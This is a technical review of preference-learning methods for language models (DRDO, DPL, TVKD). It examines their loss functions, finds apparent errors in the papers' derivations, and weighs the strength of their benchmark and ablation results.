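The first step is to train the oracle, an explicit reward model that keeps the layer for predicting words alongside the layer that outputs a score (the reward head). The training loss is 99% the usual logistic loss for reward models and 1% a language-modeling loss on the preferred responses. The language-modeling loss keeps the oracle able to generate text, and the researchers found that it also helped the oracle generalize.

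The student starts from a model that has learned from written examples, and it also gets a reward head. For each preference pair, the loss is

$$\big(g-[\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)]\big)^2-\alpha\,(1-p_w)^\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $g$ is the oracle's score gap and $\hat r$ is the score from the student's reward head. The squared term trains that head to reproduce the gap. The preference term uses the label to train the student's probabilities. Its factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ is a focal weight, a technique from image recognition that reduces the influence of examples a model already gets right. $p_w$ is the preferred response's share of the two responses' total probability, $\pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 2.

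The loss does not use a reference policy, which saves memory, and the student's reward head is unnecessary after training.

In Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation, a perfect fit determines the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but in DRDO it determines only the outputs of the separate reward head. DRDO's regression affects what the student writes only because the reward head and the word-predicting layer share the network beneath them. If a linear head could already compute the right scores from that network, the regression could succeed without changing the policy.

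Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to DRDO. The regression may still improve how the preference term generalizes by training the network to represent what makes a response good, but this would have to be tested in experiments.

### What the preference term does

In the paper's appendix, a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, with no mention of dividing by length. A 100-token response with an average probability of 0.3 per token then has a log-probability of −120, or a probability of about $10^{-52}$. A computer stores 1 minus such a small number as 1, so the denominator $1-\pi_\theta(y_l)$ has practically no effect.

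This makes an error in the printed formula easy to miss. Minimizing the formula makes the denominator smaller, which raises the probability of the rejected response, although the paper describes a decrease. The sign would matter if the researchers' code averaged log-probabilities over tokens, because $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ would then be about 0.3.

The rejected response still has an influence through the focal weight. Let $L$ be $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$, which is 120 in the example. Ignoring the denominator and the factor $\alpha$, a training step pushes the two log-probabilities with the strengths

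$$\text{up on }y_w:\ (1-p_w)^\gamma\,(1+\gamma p_wL),\qquad \text{down on }y_l:\ (1-p_w)^\gamma\,\gamma p_wL$$

The paper's analysis omits the terms containing $L$, on the grounds that $\alpha$ and the focal weight are small. But these factors multiply every term equally. For a pair with equal probabilities, the omitted term is 120 times as large as the one the paper keeps.

| Log-probability of preferred minus rejected | Focal weight | Push up on preferred | Push down on rejected |
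|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| −2 | 0.78 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The term contrasts the two responses only when their probabilities are close. If the rejected response is far more probable, the student just imitates the preferred one, and if the preferred response is far more probable, the pair has no effect. Length often determines which happens. With an average probability of 0.3 per token, a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer than the other has a log-probability 24 lower, so the student imitates it. If it is 20 tokens shorter, the pair has no effect. DPO avoids most of this problem by comparing each response's probability with its probability under the reference policy.

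The researchers present the focal weight as a way to keep learning from weak preferences, which they associate with a $p_w$ near 0.5. But $p_w$ depends on the probabilities the student assigns to the two texts, and annotators may be certain about a pair with equal probabilities or divided about a pair with very different ones. The weight is also largest when the student's probabilities most strongly favor the text labeled worse, so a pair with a flipped label can receive more weight than one with a correct label.

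When two responses are truly tied, a single preference label is random, and the preference term widens the gap between them in whichever direction the label favors. The regression does not prevent this, because equal oracle scores only make the reward head's two outputs equal. The researchers reply that they are concerned with preferences of varying strength, not with people whose tastes differ, and that an oracle with enough data should approximate human preferences. This reply supports using scores, but it doesn't address the preference term, which relies on the label.

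### The argument from ties

The theoretical case for DRDO is based on pairs that annotators find hard to separate. The paper argues that DPO underfits these pairs because its implicit reward difference goes to zero. But a difference of zero is correct when the preference probability is 50%, because the Bradley-Terry model then gives both responses equal rewards. The paper also objects, correctly, that DPO can increase the margin without limit when a near-tie has only one label, as it can for any pair with unanimous labels.

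Lemma 2 in the paper extends this criticism to reward distillation, but its proof fails because it substitutes the infinite margin derived for DPO's logistic loss into the solution of the squared loss. In that solution, the margin equals the score gap, which is zero for a tie.

An appendix gives an example in which near-ties do violate the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators prefer response 2 to response 1 90% of the time and response 3 to response 1 67% of the time, but they split evenly between responses 2 and 3. Under the model, the first two percentages imply that the reward of response 2 is 1.5 higher than that of response 3, while the even split implies that the two rewards are equal. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the result of training depends on how often each pair occurs.

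DRDO's oracle has the same problem, because it also trains on the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers consider that loss less harmful for a reward model, whose outputs are plain numbers rather than ratios of probabilities. This is a reason to expect the policy to produce less degenerate text, but the inconsistent preferences are still just as hard to fit.

### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

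To test DRDO on hard pairs, the researchers split a dataset of human comparisons of Reddit summaries. One subset contained pairs with high annotator confidence and a large edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other). Another contained pairs with low confidence and a small edit distance. On a scale from 1 to 9, mean confidence was 7.3 in the first subset and 2.7 in the second.

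They trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on each set and had it summarize 1,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4o compared DRDO's summaries with those from DPO and e-DPO, the ensemble version of reward distillation, while also seeing a human-written summary. The table gives DRDO's win rates.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Against e-DPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
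| All | 44,709 | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| High confidence, large edit distance | 10,136 | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Low confidence, small edit distance | 10,000 | 79.0% | 79.8% |

These differences are large, but they do not support the proposed explanation. DRDO's lead is about the same on the second and third sets, but it should be larger on the third if DRDO's strength were learning from uncertain pairs.

The comparison with human summaries raises further doubts because the table and text of *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* disagree. In the table, the human summary beat DRDO's 52.8% of the time, e-DPO's 54.4% and DPO's 58.5%, but according to the text, GPT-4o narrowly preferred the generated summaries. The text's claim that DRDO leads the baselines by 1.5 to 6 points does match the table.

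Against this common opponent, DRDO's advantage is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the three figures imply that DRDO would beat DPO about 56% of the time and e-DPO about 52%, far below the 80% and 78% in the direct comparisons. GPT-4o saw the human summary as a reference only in the direct comparisons, so similarity to that summary may have counted heavily there. Preferences between summaries also may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

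Stray text could account for some of the losses. In one example from the paper, the e-DPO policy's output is a reasonable summary followed by an apology for being unable to fulfill the request. A policy that often added such text would lose many comparisons even if it had learned people's preferences about summaries well.

The e-DPO baseline may also have been weaker than the original by Fisch and colleagues, whose reward models differed in length bias. The baseline's three reward models differed only in the random starting values of their reward heads.

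The researchers also grouped the articles by length, treating longer ones as further from the training data. DRDO's win rates tended to rise with length, while the baselines' win rates tended to fall. This is an encouraging sign that DRDO is robust to data unlike its training data, though length is only one way a news article can differ from a Reddit post.

### Instruction following

For a test on general instructions, the researchers trained Phi-3-Mini and four of Meta's OPT models on UltraFeedback. They sampled answers at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The table gives DRDO's win rates averaged over the four temperatures.

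| Student | Against the starting model | Against DPO | Against e-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 53% | 62% | 54% |
| OPT, 350 million | 61% | 68% | 66% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 82% | 64% | 79% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 72% | 84% | 60% |

The judge in this test was DRDO's own oracle. DRDO had trained on that oracle's scores and DPO had not, so some of DRDO's lead may reflect the oracle's particular errors. With the two larger OPT models, DRDO beat e-DPO and the starting model about equally often, which suggests that e-DPO had barely improved on the starting model. The researchers suggest that the smaller students did less well because of the length of their answers.

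AlpacaEval is a more independent test, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. On about 800 prompts, DRDO won 61.6% of comparisons with DPO and 62.0% with e-DPO, with a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. This is the paper's best evidence for DRDO, though it does not separate the effect of the scores from that of the preference term.

Because DRDO has no reference policy, its student moves further from the starting model than DPO's does. After 400 training steps, the average KL divergence per token from the starting model was 1.63 for DRDO and 0.44 for DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. The oracle preferred DRDO's answers to the starting model's on 33 of 40 prompts and DPO's on 31. With $\beta$ at 0.01, DPO's divergence rose to 1.35, but it won on only 27 prompts. DRDO therefore did better than DPO at a similarly large divergence, though 40 prompts are too few to establish that it does so in general.

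### Removing one signal at a time

The most direct test of combining the signals is an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The researchers trained reduced versions of DRDO on the Reddit data for 500 steps. GPT-4o then scored summaries of 40 news articles from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | DRDO's wins | DRDO's average score | Rival's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRDO without the reward regression | 34 of 40 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
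| DRDO without the preference term | 36 of 40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DPO loss in place of the reward regression | 32 of 40 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| IPO | 26 of 40 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the table, DRDO won more often against the version without the preference term than against the version without the regression, which suggests that the preference term contributes more. The researchers conclude instead that the regression contributes slightly more. The difference is two articles, and they say the sample is too small for it to be significant.

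Both parts appear to matter. Without the preference term, the only training signal comes from the reward head. That signal changes the shared network, but nothing trains the word-predicting layer to adjust to the changes, which may be why the summaries scored so low. The comparison without the regression is more interesting because, if it held up on a larger test, it would show that scores can improve a policy without setting a target for its probabilities.

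The third row comes closest to comparing scores with labels, because both versions keep the preference term. DRDO won 32 of 40 comparisons, but the average scores differed by only 0.04. IPO, which uses labels alone, tied with DRDO on average score but won 14 comparisons to DRDO's 26.

### Scores as weights on the label

Another approach uses the scores to decide how the model should learn from each labeled pair. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, Diverse Preference Learning. Nath also led the work on DRDO. The method's loss combines imitation of the preferred response, a contrast between the two responses, and an unlikelihood term that lowers the probability of the rejected one. It doesn't need a reference policy.

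On UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 determine the weight of each part. A response counts as accepted from 7 upward and as rejected below 4. The pairs from the earlier comparison of labels, gaps and absolute scores would receive these weights:

| Scores | Imitation | Contrast | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three pairs get different weights because the method uses absolute scores. Pairs with equal scores get no contrast, whereas DRDO's preference term can contrast them strongly. The unlikelihood term, $\log(1-\pi_\theta(y_l))$, has the correct sign this time, but it is again practically zero if $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a whole response. In that case, the policy learns almost nothing from the pair scored 2 and 1.

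Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini with two versions of the contrast and had GPT-4o compare answers from six models at once. The better version came first on 21.3% of UltraFeedback prompts. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, came first on 17.1%, and SimPO on 13.2%.

They also tested whether to keep pairs with equal scores. Dropping these pairs lowered the average win rate against four baselines, as judged by a separately trained reward model, by about 1.5 points for the better version and 3 to 4 points for the other. Two good answers that tie can thus still be useful as examples to imitate. The study does not include DPO or DRDO, so it does not show which treatment of ties works better.

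### A teacher's values added to DPO

The scores can also come from a larger policy instead of an explicit reward model. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), which trains a small student on preference labels with help from a teacher already trained with DPO.

At each point in a text, the teacher computes a raw score $Q$, called a logit, for every possible next token. TVKD combines the logits into a value:

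$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The value is high when the teacher gives high logits to many continuations of the text $s$. Each token earns a reward equal to the change in value that it causes. Added up over a response, these rewards cancel except for the value at the end minus the value at the start. Both responses start from the same prompt, so only the end values remain in the loss:

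$$-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta-\alpha\,[V(y_w)-V(y_l)]\big)$$

In effect, this is DPO with a separate offset for each pair. With enough labels, the margin settles at DPO's usual target plus $\alpha$ times the difference in end values. DPO's usual target in the sky example is 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, which worked best in the experiments, a value difference of 0.5 in favor of A raises the margin to 1.35, while a difference of 2 in favor of B lowers it to −0.4 and reverses the preference. With a single label per pair, the margin still has no finite optimum, and the offset only changes how soon training slows down.

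This conflicts with the paper's main theoretical claim, that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Kwon and colleagues base that claim on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about rewards of this form, which applies here only if the value at the end is the same for every response. The proof treats the end state as separate from the choices that led to it, but in text generation the end state is the complete response, which those choices determine.

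What the teacher has learned also does not fully determine the value. Adding 1 to all the logits at some point in a text raises the value there by 1 but leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. In one test, the added reward ranked the preferred response higher in only 25.8% of pairs, when guessing would score 50%. The log-probability did worse, at 19.6%.

The experimental results are nevertheless favorable. The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, a 1-billion-parameter student and two preference datasets. The baselines include a form of reward distillation that matches the student's margins to the teacher's, and ADPA, which trains the student on its own responses with feedback from the teacher. The table gives MT-Bench scores assigned by a smaller version of GPT-4o.

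| Method | Signal | DPO-Mix-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| DPO | Labels | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| Reward distillation | Teacher's margins | 3.61 | 3.58 |
| ADPA | Teacher's feedback on new responses | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| TVKD | Labels and teacher's values | 3.97 | 3.98 |

TVKD did better than training on either labels or the teacher's margins alone, as one would hope from a combined method. But reward distillation was at a disadvantage because its oracle was a DPO policy's implicit reward, and explicit reward models are often more accurate. Kwon and colleagues also tried six values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for their own method.

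The teacher's preference training seems to matter. When the teacher was trained only on written examples, TVKD scored 3.73 on the HelpSteer2 data, slightly below DPO without any teacher. The researchers warn that a teacher with inaccurate values could harm the student.

Differences of a few tenths on MT-Bench may not mean much in these experiments. When the researchers replaced the value with the teacher's average logit, the MT-Bench score fell from 3.97 to 3.45, below the starting model's score. Yet in direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, this variant won 49.4% of the time against standard TVKD.
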